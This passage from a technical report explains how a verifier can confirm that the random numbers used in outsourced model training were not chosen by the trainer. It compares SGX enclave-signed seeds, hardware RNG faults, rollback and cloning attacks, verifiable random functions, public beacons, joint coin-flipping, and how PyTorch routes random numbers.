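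Signing only the seed saves data, but the framework then expands the seed into a mask outside the enclave, where the trainer could interfere with the result. Signing the whole mask would fix the value of every bit, but it still wouldn't show that the dropout layer applied the mask. The verifier can regenerate the mask from the seed in either case, so the extra data would add little.

### Where the randomness comes from

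The protocol depends on the master seed and the signing key, and the enclave needs real randomness to generate both. Intel processors have a hardware generator that collects physical noise, processes it with a cipher and uses it to seed a second generator. The second generator's output goes into a queue shared by the whole chip. Programs get random numbers from the hardware through two instructions, RDRAND and RDSEED. Intel's *Digital Random Number Generator Software Implementation Guide* recommends RDRAND for cryptographic keys and RDSEED for seeding software generators. Either instruction can fail when demand is high, so each sets a flag that shows whether the number is valid.

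*CROSSTALK*, by Ragab, Milburn and colleagues, points out that the RDRAND and RDSEED instructions are the only local sources of randomness in an SGX enclave. The attacker may control everything else on the machine. The processor's time counter is unavailable in most versions of SGX, and where an enclave can read it, an attacker can determine or narrow down its value.

Many enclaves use sgx_read_rand, a ready-made function that calls RDRAND repeatedly for 32 bits at a time and copies the results directly into the output. PyTorch takes its default seed from the same function when it runs in SGX. Developers can test enclave code without the hardware protection in a simulation mode, where the function returns only pseudorandom numbers, according to Docs.rs' *Function sgx_trts::trts::rsgx_read_rand*, which documents a Rust version. A verifier that requires a valid hardware quote will reject a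 simulated enclave.

A confidential virtual machine runs a full operating system, such as Linux, which normally gathers randomness from many sources, chiefly the exact times at which devices interrupt the processor. In a confidential virtual machine, the host delivers those interrupts. Kleen and Reshetova warn in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* that the host can therefore observe or influence the state of the Linux generator.

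In January 2024, Shutemov, in *[RFC] Randomness on confidential computing platforms*, described how a host could exploit this. The host uses several cores to call RDRAND and RDSEED so often that the instructions start to fail in the virtual machine. Linux then falls back on timing as its source of randomness, and the host controls the timing. His proposed patch made the virtual machine keep trying until it got a number. The host could still make the virtual machine hang, but a host can always stop a virtual machine, and the usual threat model excludes such attacks.

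Other kernel developers disagreed about how serious this was. Dave Hansen called it "a theoretical attack with theoretical buggy software" and suggested a warning in the system log. Elena Reshetova objected that a warning would help nobody, because a program that requests random bytes from Linux gets no sign if they are weak, and few people check the log.

Linux adopted a rule that is stricter than a warning but covers only startup. Donenfeld (2024), in *x86/coco*, made confidential virtual machines request 256 bits from RDRAND when they boot and halt if the request fails. He wrote the change on 26 March 2024, and it joined the kernel's urgent fixes on 4 April. Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken* places it just before the third test release of Linux 6.9. Donenfeld considered later failures a much more theoretical concern because the generator already has a good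 seed by then. That is reasonable for an operating system, but a randomness service can easily go further by calling RDRAND itself when it draws the master seed and stopping if the call fails.

A verifier can check whether a virtual machine follows the Linux rule. On Intel TDX, the startup firmware hashes the kernel and its command line into the measurement, so the verifier can refuse old kernels and unsafe options.

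### Faults in the hardware generator

An enclave with correct code can still sign bad numbers if its hardware is faulty. In the past six years, for example, one hardware fault leaked good numbers and another produced bad ones.

The CrossTalk attack, disclosed on 9 June 2020, let a program on one processor core read random numbers delivered to another. Many Intel chips passed the results of RDRAND and RDSEED through a buffer shared by all cores, where each result stayed until another replaced it. Attackers could read the buffer through a known family of processor flaws. A busy program could replace the number within a few hundred processor cycles, so they had to read it quickly. Ragab and colleagues got round this by repeatedly interrupting the enclave, as an operating system can, so that it made only one RDRAND call at a time.

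One attack targeted an enclave that used ECDSA, a common signature scheme. Each ECDSA signature uses a secret random number, and anyone who learns it can calculate the private key. The attack recovered the key from a single signature in 92 of 100 attempts. An even simpler version read the random values while the enclave was generating its key. Key generation is the first step of the signed-seed protocol. A trainer with that key could sign any seeds it chose, and the verifier could not tell them from genuine ones.

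Ragab and colleagues tested ten processors, and only a server-class Xeon was safe. Intel's server chips did not yet support SGX, so cloud providers that offered SGX used vulnerable processors. Intel (2022) also lists a third exposed instruction, EGETKEY, which gives an enclave the keys it uses to protect its stored data.

Intel fixed the leak with an update to the processor's internal code that slowed the random-number instructions. An RDRAND call went from 433 cycles to 5,212. At that speed and 64 bits per call, generating a dropout mask of 1,048,576 bits would take about 85 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds at 4 GHz. A 256-bit seed would take about 5 microseconds, which is another reason to use hardware randomness only for the master seed.

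Signing with EdDSA, as Ragab and colleagues recommend, can also reduce the exposure because it needs no new random number for each signature. The enclave then depends on the hardware generator only when it creates its key and draws the master seed, although a leak at that moment would still compromise the key or the seed.

The more recent fault affected AMD's Zen 5 processors. In October 2025, AMD announced that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED could return zero far too often while reporting success. The 64-bit form worked correctly. AMD released a fix for its main server line, EPYC 9005, on 28 October, and scheduled fixes for most of its other affected chips for November and December.

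Suppose a generator on an unpatched chip builds its master seed from eight 32-bit values. Every false zero removes 32 bits of uncertainty, so if six of the eight are false zeros, 64 bits remain. If all eight are, anyone can guess the seed. The enclave's signature and attestation would still be valid, because the right code ran on genuine hardware.

AMD suggested using the 64-bit form or treating zero as a failure and trying again. Retrying adds almost no overhead with 32-bit values, because a working generator returns zero only about once in 4.3 billion calls. The Linux startup rule relies on RDRAND, which AMD does not list as affected.

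A second source of randomness would protect against undiscovered faults. Ragab and colleagues suggest that an enclave could get random data from a trusted server over an encrypted connection. In training, the verifier could provide this data. The enclave would hash the verifier's value together with its own to produce the master seed, which would be unpredictable if either value was. This doesn't limit restarts, because each restart still changes the enclave's value.

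### Replay, restart and rollback

Even with a perfect generator, the trainer can cheat. The simplest way is to replay an old signed seed, presenting it as new. The run and step labels prevent this.

A restart is harder to detect. The trainer switches the enclave off and starts it again, which erases its memory. Unless the enclave has saved something, it creates a new key and draws a new master seed, with no sign that it has run before.

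Enclaves can save data by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the right enclave on the same processor can obtain. But the trainer controls the disk that holds the sealed file. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a TEE protects a program only while it is running. After a shutdown, the trainer can perform a rollback by replacing the latest file with an older copy, which the enclave will still decrypt. If that copy dates from before the enclave drew its master seed, the enclave will draw another.

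Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. Kleen and Reshetova point out that the usual Linux tools for encrypting disks and detecting changes don't protect against rollback. They recommend storage elsewhere on the network, beyond the attacker's control. They also advise against letting the virtual machine move memory to disk, because the host could roll that back too. An attacker with physical access may be able to restore old memory contents while the machine is running.

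The trainer can also roll back the software. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attacker who reinstalls an outdated enclave with a known flaw to access its sealed data. SGX makes developers choose between two kinds of sealing, which is a hard choice for a training run that lasts weeks. If they tie the data to one exact version of the code, the enclave cannot read it after a security update. Tying it to the developer's signing key avoids this problem, but older versions may then be able to open the data as well.

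Finally, the trainer can run several copies of the enclave at once, which is known as cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, studied 72 proposed SGX systems and found roughly 20% of them vulnerable to it. Some of these had rollback protection, which doesn't detect other running copies of an enclave.

### How many draws an attacker needs

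If a fraction $p$ of all seeds suits the attacker, the probability of finding at least one in $n$ independent draws is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 1/1{,}000$, a single honest draw helps the attacker 0.1% of the time. The probability of getting at least one helpful draw rises to 63% after 1,000 restarts and 99% after about 4,600. If a restart takes one second, 4,600 restarts take 77 minutes, or less than a minute with 100 clones.

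For some goals, the attacker can realistically expect one seed in 1,000 to work. For example, a random shuffle puts three particular training examples in the last tenth of an epoch about once in 1,000 tries. The attacker can check this from the seed without training a model. If the goal is a more accurate model, however, the attacker may have to train with each seed to test it, which takes more compute than restarting the enclave.

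A trainer who restarts the enclave a million times to re-draw its random numbers has a good chance of getting a one-in-a-million result, but the masks needed for the neuron separation attack have a probability of only $2^{-128}$ for each reserved neuron in a mini-batch. Signed seeds therefore make that attack practically impossible if the framework uses them correctly, even when the trainer can restart the enclave freely. Attacks that rely on moderately lucky orders or initial weights remain possible.

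### Counters

The traditional protection against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. In *Trustee*, the enclave increases the counter, reads it and seals the value in a file together with its secret keys. When it later opens the file, it compares the stored value with the counter. An older file contains a smaller number, so the enclave rejects it.

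The enclave has to increase the counter before it releases a seed. Otherwise the trainer could look at the seed, cut the power before the counter changed and try again. *Proof of Luck* (2017), a blockchain design in which random numbers drawn by enclaves help decide whose block wins, faces the same problem because every participant wants a lucky number. According to *The Forking Way* (2024), each Proof of Luck enclave increases the machine's counter before drawing a number and checks it again before signing the result. If several copies run at once, each one increases the counter, so all but one find an unexpected value at the second check.

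Counters are slow. *Trustee* gives 80 to 200 milliseconds per operation, so using a counter at every step would add two to six hours to a run of 100,000 steps. With a master seed, one increment per run is enough, so the delay hardly matters.

Counters also have two more serious weaknesses. First, each counter belongs to one machine, so a trainer with 50 machines has at least 50 draws. Second, a trainer can bypass the counter by starting the enclave without its sealed file. The enclave then creates a new key and a new counter, as it would on its first run, and has no record of having run before. SGX prevents anyone from recreating an old counter with a lower value, but it allows up to 256 counters per enclave.

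Training jobs may also have to move between machines, but a hardware counter stays on the original machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes TALOS, a system that moves the counter values along with the enclave and stops if the new machine doesn't load them correctly. Commercial TEEs rarely offer a counter at all, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*.

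A group of machines can replace the hardware counter by storing the latest state for one another. Keshavarzi and colleagues designed such a storage system, TEE-REX, which restores lost state without special hardware as long as rollbacks don't happen too often. It offers little protection if the trainer owns the whole group, because the trainer could then roll back all the machines at once.

Even a reliable counter can stop an honest trainer's run. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes between detecting a rollback and recovering from it. A system that only detects rollbacks never continues from old data, but it may lose its work and be unable to continue. If the power fails after the counter has increased but before the enclave has saved its seed, the run cannot continue and the trainer has to request another draw, which a dishonest trainer could also do.

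### One registered draw per run

The verifier can avoid most of these problems by recording the draw before anyone sees a seed. The trainer first submits its commitments to the data and settings. The enclave then draws the master seed but releases only a signed hash of it. The verifier records the first hash it receives for that run, along with the enclave's public key, and sends back a signed receipt. The enclave releases seeds only after checking the receipt, and it includes the recorded hash in everything it signs.

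The trainer can still restart the enclave before registration, but this doesn't help, because the hash doesn't reveal whether a seed is favourable. After registration, the verifier rejects seeds from any other draw. The enclave can safely seal its key and master seed, since neither changes during the run and an old copy therefore produces the same seeds as a new one. Registration takes one message per run and replaces the hardware counter.

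This only works if the master seed is secret and unpredictable when the verifier registers it. A trainer with an attack like CrossTalk could read the seed before registration and restart until it found a good one. If a fault like the one in Zen 5 left few possible seeds, the trainer could hash them all and look for a match.

The receipt is necessary because an SGX enclave has no trusted connection to the network. *Trustee* notes that the enclave cannot directly check what an outside system has recorded, and that the host can block or delay the enclave's messages. The verifier's public key must therefore be part of the measured code. If the trainer could supply the key, it could sign its own receipts.

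If a regulator arrives only after training has finished, a public log could register runs instead, by accepting one hash per run and publishing it with the date. The log's operator could collude with the trainer, for instance by secretly replacing an entry, so independent observers need to keep copies. The log also needs a rule about what counts as a run, or a trainer could register the same project under several names.

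Under a strict limit of one draw, an honest trainer could not restart with a new seed after a power cut. Allowing a few draws adds little risk. If one seed in 1,000 suits the attacker, three registrations give the attacker a 0.3% chance of getting one, and ten give about 1%. The verifier has to count abandoned registrations and show them on the certificate, because a trainer could otherwise get many more draws by falsely claiming power cuts. A trainer who openly registers several runs, completes them all and delivers only the best model breaks none of these rules.

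## Proving random numbers with a verifiable random function

An enclave's signature on a seed is only as trustworthy as the chip that holds the signing key. A verifiable random function (VRF) doesn't depend on the chip in this way, but whoever owns the secret key can compute every output in advance, so the rest of the protocol has to prevent them from exploiting that knowledge.

### Three algorithms and three properties

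In *Verifiable Random Functions*, Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999) started from the kind of keyed function that the enclave uses to derive its seeds. Nobody without the key can check its outputs, so the key's owner can announce a false value undetected. Publishing the key would let others check the outputs, but it would also let them compute all the other values. A VRF lets the owner prove one value while the rest stay unpredictable.

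A verifiable random function consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret key and a matching public key. Evaluation takes the secret key and an input, and returns an output and a proof. The same key and input always give the same output. Verification takes the public key, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

Correctness means that honestly generated outputs pass verification. Uniqueness means that no input has two different outputs that pass, even if the key was generated dishonestly. Micali and colleagues define the third property, pseudorandomness, in terms of an adversary who can request outputs and proofs for any inputs before choosing a new one. The adversary then receives either the true output for the new input or a random string, with equal probability, and must guess which it received. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient adversary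 guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time.

Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (RFC 9381) that the outputs do not look random to everyone. The key's owner can recompute them, and anyone who has the proof for an input can recognise the right output. In their constructions, anyone with the proof can compute the output directly from it, so keeping a number secret requires keeping its proof secret too.

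### Why a signature is not enough

Hashing an ordinary signature would not give a VRF because, as Micali and colleagues explain, most secure signature schemes allow several valid signatures on one message.

A deterministic signing algorithm doesn't stop a dishonest trainer from choosing its seed. An honest signer using EdDSA, for example, always produces the same signature on the same message, because the scheme derives its internal random number from the key and the message. But the verifier cannot see how the signer obtained that number. A dishonest trainer could sign "step 500" with a thousand different internal numbers, hash each signature into a seed and keep the seed it liked best. All thousand signatures would pass verification. To prevent this, the verifier must accept only one value for a given key and message, however the signer computes it.

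The enclave protocol avoids this problem because the enclave derives the seed before signing it, so a second valid signature on the same seed does not help the trainer.

### The elliptic-curve construction

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. A computer can quickly calculate $xB$, the sum of $x$ copies of a point $B$, even when $x$ is enormous, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover such an $x$ from $B$ and $xB$ on an ordinary computer. The specification fixes the curve and the point $B$, whose multiples form a group of $q$ points.

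The owner picks a secret number $x$ and publishes

$$Y = xB$$

To evaluate the function at an input $\alpha$, the owner hashes $\alpha$ and the public key to a point $H$ on the curve, and computes

$$\Gamma = xH, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Hash}(f\,\Gamma)$$

Here $\beta$ is the output and $f$ is a small constant that depends on the curve. For the proof, the owner derives another secret number $k$ from the secret key and $H$, then computes

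$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(Y, H, \Gamma, kB, kH), \qquad s = k + cx \bmod q$$

The proof consists of $\Gamma$, $c$ and $s$. The verifier works out $H$ from the input and calculates

$$U = sB - cY, \qquad V = sH - c\,\Gamma$$

The verifier accepts if $\mathrm{Hash}(Y, H, \Gamma, U, V)$ equals $c$. For an honest proof, $U = (k + cx)B - cxB = kB$ and likewise $V = kH$, so the prover and verifier hash the same five points.

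The check shows that multiplying $B$ by $x$ gives $Y$ and multiplying $H$ by the same $x$ gives $\Gamma$. To get a different output, the owner would have to replace $\Gamma$ with another point. The equations would then hold for only one value of $c$, and the owner gets $c$ from the hash only after choosing everything else. Since $c$ has 128 bits, each attempt succeeds with probability about $2^{-128}$.

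A dishonest owner can still make many valid proofs for one input by varying $k$, as with a signature. This is harmless because $k$ doesn't affect the output, and the factor $f$ removes a small variation in $\Gamma$ that the check allows. But if a programmer used the bytes of the whole proof as the random number, the trainer could generate proofs until one gave a favorable number, as it could with signatures.

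$k$ must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can solve the equation for $s$ and obtain $x$. The construction derives $k$ from the secret key, as EdDSA does, so it needs no new physical randomness.

Some public keys are unsafe even though uniqueness holds. If the owner chooses $x = 0$, $\Gamma$ is the curve's zero point for every input, so the output never changes, but the proofs still pass. A dropout layer seeded this way would use the same mask at every step. On edwards25519, one of the two curves in the specification, eight points cause this problem, and the verifier has to turn on an optional key check to reject them.

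Goldberg and colleagues also specify a VRF based on RSA, an older public-key system, but its uniqueness holds only if whoever generated the keys was honest. They forbid its use where an adversary might generate the keys, which rules it out for a trainer that generates its own.

### Storage and computing time

A proof on edwards25519 takes 80 bytes: 32 for $\Gamma$, 16 for $c$ and 32 for $s$. On the other curve, P-256, it takes 81. Nobody has to store the output, because the verifier can calculate it from the proof. One proof per step over 100,000 steps therefore takes

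$$100{,}000 \times 80 = 8{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 8 megabytes. The enclave's 32-byte seeds with a 64-byte EdDSA signature on each would take 9.6 megabytes, so the two methods need about the same storage. With an RSA key of 2,048 bits, each proof is 256 bytes long and the total is 25.6 megabytes.

A separate proof for each of 24 dropout layers would increase the 8 megabytes of proofs to 192. The program can avoid this by expanding one output per step into seeds for all the layers. Malavolta, in *Key-Homomorphic and Aggregate Verifiable Random Functions*, studies functions whose proofs anyone can compress into a digest whose size doesn't depend on the number of proofs. Training has little need for this compression, since 8 megabytes is only the size of two million four-byte weights.

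Computing time isn't a problem either. For each proof, the owner does three multiplications of a point by a large number, and the verifier does four. A modern processor does each multiplication in a fraction of a millisecond, so 100,000 proofs take minutes at most.

### Applying it to a training run

Whether the proofs are worth anything depends on the order of events:

1. The key holder generates a key pair. The verifier checks the public key and records it.
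2. The trainer commits to the data, the code and the settings, and the verifier records the commitment.
3. At a time agreed in advance, after both records exist, a public randomness beacon publishes a fresh value $R$.
4. For each step $t$, the key holder evaluates the VRF at an input made up of the run number, the commitment, $R$ and $t$.
5. The training program expands the output into that step's random choices and stores the proof.
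6. The verifier checks the proofs and recomputes the choices.

The VRF output on edwards25519 is 64 bytes, which is enough for a whole training step. The program hashes it with the same purpose and layer labels as the enclave protocol and seeds a random number generator with each hash. If the program shuffles the data once per epoch, it uses the epoch number instead of the step number for the shuffle.

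The settings must specify how the program converts random bits into choices. Suppose it picks one of 200 examples by taking a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and keeping the remainder after division by 200. The first 56 examples then come up twice as often as the others. Drawing again whenever the byte is 200 or more removes the bias. Alternatively, the program can take the remainder of a 64-byte number, which makes the bias too small to matter.

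Privacy noise must have its own inputs, but it can use the same key. The key holder can reveal the output and proof for a dropout mask without helping anyone predict the noise at another input, whereas releasing a single master seed would expose everything derived from it. An auditor can also check a few steps while the numbers for the other steps stay secret, which is useful in DP-SGD, where the choice of examples is secret.

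However, an ordinary VRF proof cannot verify the noise while keeping it secret, because the proof reveals the VRF output and therefore the noise. The trainer would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof would have to show that the noise came from a valid VRF output, and it would take far more computation to produce than the VRF proof.

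Even a complete set of valid proofs says nothing about whether the training used the numbers, which needs a separate check.

### Who should hold the key

If the trainer holds the key, it can complete the run without contacting anyone else, but it knows the entire random sequence once the beacon value is published. This is harmless for initial weights, augmentation and dropout masks, because by then the trainer can no longer change the data or the code. If new data arrive during the run, however, the trainer could arrange them to suit an order it already knows, so each new portion needs its own commitment and a later beacon value.

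If the customer holds the key, the trainer learns each number only when the customer releases it. The customer can also insist on a single commitment per run. But the customer has to stay available throughout training, although it could release the outputs for a thousand steps at a time. A customer who does all the checking doesn't need a VRF, because it could send the trainer an ordinary random seed and keep a copy. The proofs are useful when a regulator wants evidence that the customer did not choose the numbers, or when the trainer fears that the customer will later dispute them.

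A third party could keep the numbers from both. It would have to stay online, and it could secretly help the trainer by revealing outputs early or by trying inputs until one gave a good result. Several organisations can reduce this risk by sharing the key so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each output.

### Searching for a favourable key or input

Without the beacon value, the trainer would know all the inputs in advance and could generate keys until it found one whose sequence it liked. Restarting an enclave allows the same re-drawing, but 4,600 attempts take 77 minutes that way and only seconds with new keys.

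Even if the key is fixed first, the trainer can still search over inputs. The trainer picks the random string that goes into the commitment, and each new string changes the commitment, and therefore the sequence of random numbers, without any change to the data or code. Adding a space to a comment in the code would also change the commitment.

A trainer may also construct a key whose outputs are not evenly distributed. The original definition of a VRF allows this because it guarantees pseudorandomness only for honestly generated keys (Giunta and Stewart, 2024). Giunta and Stewart propose an additional property, unbiasability, which roughly means that nobody can produce keys that behave differently from honestly generated ones on random inputs.

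In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues examined 20 published constructions whose security proofs don't treat a hash function as perfectly random. None is fully unbiasable, and 13 fail even the weakest test of unbiasability, in which the adversary publishes a key and a guess, then receives a random input. The function fails if its output matches the guess noticeably more often than chance would allow.

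One of their attacks works on functions whose secret key contains a number $a_i$ for each bit of the input. The function multiplies the numbers whose bit is 1 and uses the product to form the output. The attacker sets $a_i = b^i$ for some number $b$, so the product depends only on the sum of the positions of the 1 bits. For a 256-bit input, this sum has only 32,897 possible values, so the function has at most that many outputs instead of the enormous range it should have, and an attacker can list them all.

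Carnemolla and colleagues note that hashing a verifiable random function's output together with a salt makes the function unbiasable, provided the hash behaves like a random function. This takes little computation. The elliptic-curve construction in RFC 9381 already ends with a hash. Goldberg and colleagues state that its outputs remain unpredictable even if the key is malicious, as long as the verifier checks the key and the input is unpredictable.

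Unbiasability doesn't protect against a trainer that knows the inputs when it chooses its key, because the trainer can generate a thousand ordinary keys and pick the one whose outputs it prefers. The definitions all assume that the inputs arrive after the keys, so an unbiasable VRF needs a beacon or some other source of unpredictable input that arrives after the key is chosen.

### Beacons and delay functions

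If the beacon value is published only after the verifier has recorded the key and the commitment, the trainer cannot search for a favorable sequence in advance. If it dislikes the sequence it gets, it can only abandon the run and register another, so the verifier has to count these attempts, as it would with an enclave.

The beacon shifts this power from the trainer to the beacon's operators, who could choose the value to suit a particular trainer or reveal it before the commitment. A beacon run by several organisations is safer, but it usually requires a majority, or some other minimum number, of them to be honest.

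A public blockchain can also act as a beacon, because each block's hash is hard to predict and anyone can look it up later. But the miner who produces a block sees its hash first and can discard the block. If a miner working with the trainer discards one block, they get a second draw, which raises a 0.1% chance of a favourable seed to about 0.2%. The miner also loses the block's reward, so the attack is expensive and gains very little unless the miner can repeat it many times.

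A verifiable delay function makes it even harder for a miner to bias $R$. Computing the function takes a set time, even with many processors, but anyone can check the result quickly. Suppose the protocol applies a one-hour delay function to the block hash and uses the result as $R$. The miner would need an hour to find out whether $R$ is favourable, but has to publish the block within minutes or risk losing the block's place in the chain.

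The delay helps only against someone with a deadline. A trainer with no time limit on searching before it registers its key could run the one-hour function on a thousand inputs in parallel, using a thousand processors, and have a thousand results after an hour. A delay function can therefore strengthen a beacon, but the key and commitment must still come first.

### The case against determinism

Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, object to VRFs for a more basic reason. Once the public key is published, every input has one fixed output. If the key holder and the person who chooses the inputs work together, they can predict all the results. Even with an honest key holder, someone who can influence the input may be able to compare many results and submit the one they prefer. Yeoh and colleagues want a source that produces a fresh value each time and still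 lets anyone check where it came from.

Their alternative uses a quantum computer. A client derives a set of random quantum circuits from the latest block hash. A provider runs each circuit, measures the result and posts the resulting strings of bits on the blockchain before a deadline. Some strings are much more likely than others, and a quantum computer that runs the circuit tends to return the likely ones. An ordinary computer would have to simulate the circuit to find them, which should take too long. The verifier later calculates a score for a random subset $S$ of the circuits:

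$$\text{score} = \frac{2^n}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} p_i(z_i) - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of quantum bits, $z_i$ is the string the provider returned for circuit $i$, and $p_i(z_i)$ is the probability of that string in a perfect run. An ideal quantum computer scores about 1, and guessing scores about 0. A high enough score is evidence that the strings contain real randomness. The verifier then mixes the strings with a second random source to get an unbiased number. The verifier uses the first transcript posted after a set time, so that the client can't run the protocol several times and choose a result.

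Both objections are correct when the trainer holds its own key, because the same company then holds the key and chooses the inputs. But a late beacon value $R$ resolves both, because the trainer cannot compare results before $R$ appears or change the input afterwards. The trainer can still predict the rest of the sequence, but most random choices in training only need to be unbiased.

Determinism is also useful in training because the verifier has to reproduce a step's random numbers to check that step, and a deterministic function lets it do so from a short proof. Quantum sampling for each of 100,000 steps would require 100,000 timed exchanges with a quantum provider, and Yeoh and colleagues acknowledge that protocols of this type take a lot of computation to verify. The results would also be public, so they couldn't keep mini-batch choices secret.

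Their method would be better used to supply $R$ once per run. Yeoh and colleagues note that users of an ordinary beacon have no guarantee of a fresh value if all its operators are corrupt. Quantum sampling could reduce that risk, although the circuits still come from a block hash that a miner may be able to influence. Its security also depends on the assumption that no ordinary computer can find the likely strings before the deadline.

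### Uses in machine learning

VRFs are an established tool in blockchains. Badertscher, Gaži and colleagues (2022) name Algorand and Cardano as systems that need them for fair lotteries. Machine-learning researchers have proposed them for several tasks, and the designs below differ in how keys and inputs are chosen.

*zkUnlearner* uses the VRF to pick mini-batches, to prevent one way of faking data removal. Otherwise, the trainer could look for a mini-batch that leaves out the deleted example but produces nearly the same gradient as one that contains it. Training on this substitute keeps the example's influence in the model, even though the trainer never used the example according to the records. If one of 1,024 examples is deleted and each mini-batch holds ten, a trainer who can choose freely has about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible mini-batches. Selecting them with verified random numbers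 leaves only 103 in each epoch.

This makes a match much less likely, but the paper doesn't calculate how unlikely, because that depends on the model, the data and how close the gradients have to be. The method also doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example, since any mini-batch with the copy has much the same effect. For that case the paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof that compares gradients and flags suspicious examples. The design lets the trainer generate the random values at any time before the removal, which is safe only if the trainer cannot choose among keys or inputs at that stage.

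*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) applies VRFs to selecting participants. In federated learning, a server chooses some participants in each round, and a cryptographic protocol can hide their individual updates so that the server sees only the sum. A dishonest server can get around this by selecting one victim together with participants it controls, then subtracting the controlled participants' updates from the sum to recover the victim's update.

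The server can even do this without accomplices. It selects the victim and some others in one round, selects the same others without the victim in the next, and compares the two sums. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, six of whom took part in each round. They applied an existing attack to the difference and correctly determined whether a particular image was in the victim's data 74.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

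In the defence proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, each participant has its own VRF key and evaluates the function on a random value from a blockchain. The output determines whether the participant joins the round, and the proof lets the others check this. The server plays no part in the selection. They also show why the blockchain value is necessary. If the selection depended only on the registered keys and the round number, dishonest participants could wait until everyone else had registered and then try different keys until the selection favoured them or included a chosen victim.

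*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* comes closest to the protocol for training, although it covers the use of finished models. Participants register their public keys, and a base seed $r$ comes from the blockchain. For each step $t$ of the computation, an unbiasable VRF takes $r$ and $t$ and outputs the random numbers and a proof. The same method would work for training steps.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, manage without a VRF. They design a system in which people train models in return for a reward, and they calculate the seed as

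$$\phi = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{previous block},\ \text{trainer's identity})$$

Anyone can compute this seed and all the mini-batches that follow from it, so the trainer has no secret key to choose and no proof to store. A trainer who submits a model trained earlier on a different seed fails the check. Including the trainer's identity in the seed stops someone else from presenting the finished model as their own.

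The seed is fair only if the trainer cannot choose its inputs. A trainer who could register under many names could choose among many seeds, and one who could decide when to start could wait for a block that gives a favorable seed. When a customer contracts with a known company, the verifier can fix both the name and the block in advance. The sequence then offers everything that a VRF with a beacon does, except secrecy.

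### Choosing a source of random numbers

The trainer and verifier can also produce a seed without a beacon, through joint coin-flipping. The trainer picks a random number $a$ and sends a commitment to it. The verifier replies with its own random number $b$. The trainer then reveals $a$, and both calculate the seed as $\mathrm{Hash}(a, b)$. The seed is fair if at least one of them picked its number at random. Since the trainer sees the result first, it may refuse to reveal $a$ when it dislikes the seed, so a refusal has to count as an abandoned run.

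Micali and colleagues wanted to avoid joint coin-flipping in their definition because it requires interaction. That is less of a problem in outsourced training, where the trainer and customer exchange messages anyway. The greater weakness of joint coin-flipping is that a regulator who arrives later cannot tell whether the two sides secretly agreed on $a$ and $b$.

The table assumes 100,000 training steps and, for the VRF, a trainer who holds the key and uses a late beacon value.

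| Source | Whom the verifier has to trust | Who learns the numbers | Cost | When a false number comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRF | The beacon's operators | The trainer, and anyone who receives the proofs | 8 MB of proofs and a few minutes of computing | When someone checks the proofs, usually after training |
| Enclave signature | The chip maker and the enclave's code | The trainer, except for privacy noise that stays inside | 9.6 MB of signed seeds, plus suitable hardware and attestation | Before use, if the framework checks signatures honestly |
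| Beacon alone | The beacon's operators | Everyone, once the value is public | One public value per run | When someone recomputes the random choices |
| Joint coin-flipping | Nobody else, if the verifier took part; otherwise at least one of the two parties | The trainer and the verifier | Three messages per run | When someone recomputes the random choices |

Joint coin-flipping is the simplest choice for a customer who only wants to rule out manipulated dropout masks or initial weights. A beacon is better if strangers must be able to check the run later. A VRF is worth the extra work when the numbers must stay hidden from outsiders but an auditor still needs to check some of them. Only the enclave can also hide numbers from the trainer while training uses them, so it remains the natural choice for privacy noise.

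## Splitting a training framework between trusted and untrusted parts

Signing a seed takes only a small program, but adding privacy noise inside a TEE means moving part of the training framework in too. A builder can draw the boundary in four places. The TEE can hold only the generator, or it can also hold the optimiser (the code that updates the weights) and some checks, while a GPU outside does the heavy arithmetic. The whole framework can also run in an enclave, or in a confidential virtual machine connected to a GPU with its own protected mode. The choice affects how much the builder has to rewrite, how much code the verifier has to trust and how long training takes.

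### The route of a random number through PyTorch

PyTorch draws random numbers from one default Mersenne Twister generator for the CPU and a Philox generator for each GPU. Its seeding function gives all of them the same seed, but after that they run separately.

The data loader shuffles the data with a new generator, which it seeds with a number drawn from the CPU generator. If several worker processes load and augment the examples, the loader draws another number and seeds each worker with that number plus the worker's index. Going from four workers to eight therefore changes the random crops and flips, even if the seed, data and code stay the same.

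Runs on several GPUs or machines usually shuffle differently. PyTorch's distributed sampler ignores the default generators and seeds its own with the epoch number plus a setting that defaults to zero. Anyone who knows this can predict the data order, and a defence that protected only the default generators would not prevent this.

Dropout on a GPU uses Philox, which can compute any number in its sequence directly from the seed and the number's position. When training reaches a dropout layer, the CPU sends the GPU only the seed and a starting position. Thousands of GPU threads then compute their own random numbers, compare them with the dropout rate, and keep or zero the corresponding values. The CPU moves the starting position forward so that the next layer gets new numbers. The random numbers exist only briefly, inside the GPU program (the kernel) that uses them. Some attention kernels,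 which combine several operations in one program, recompute the mask during the backward pass instead of storing it.

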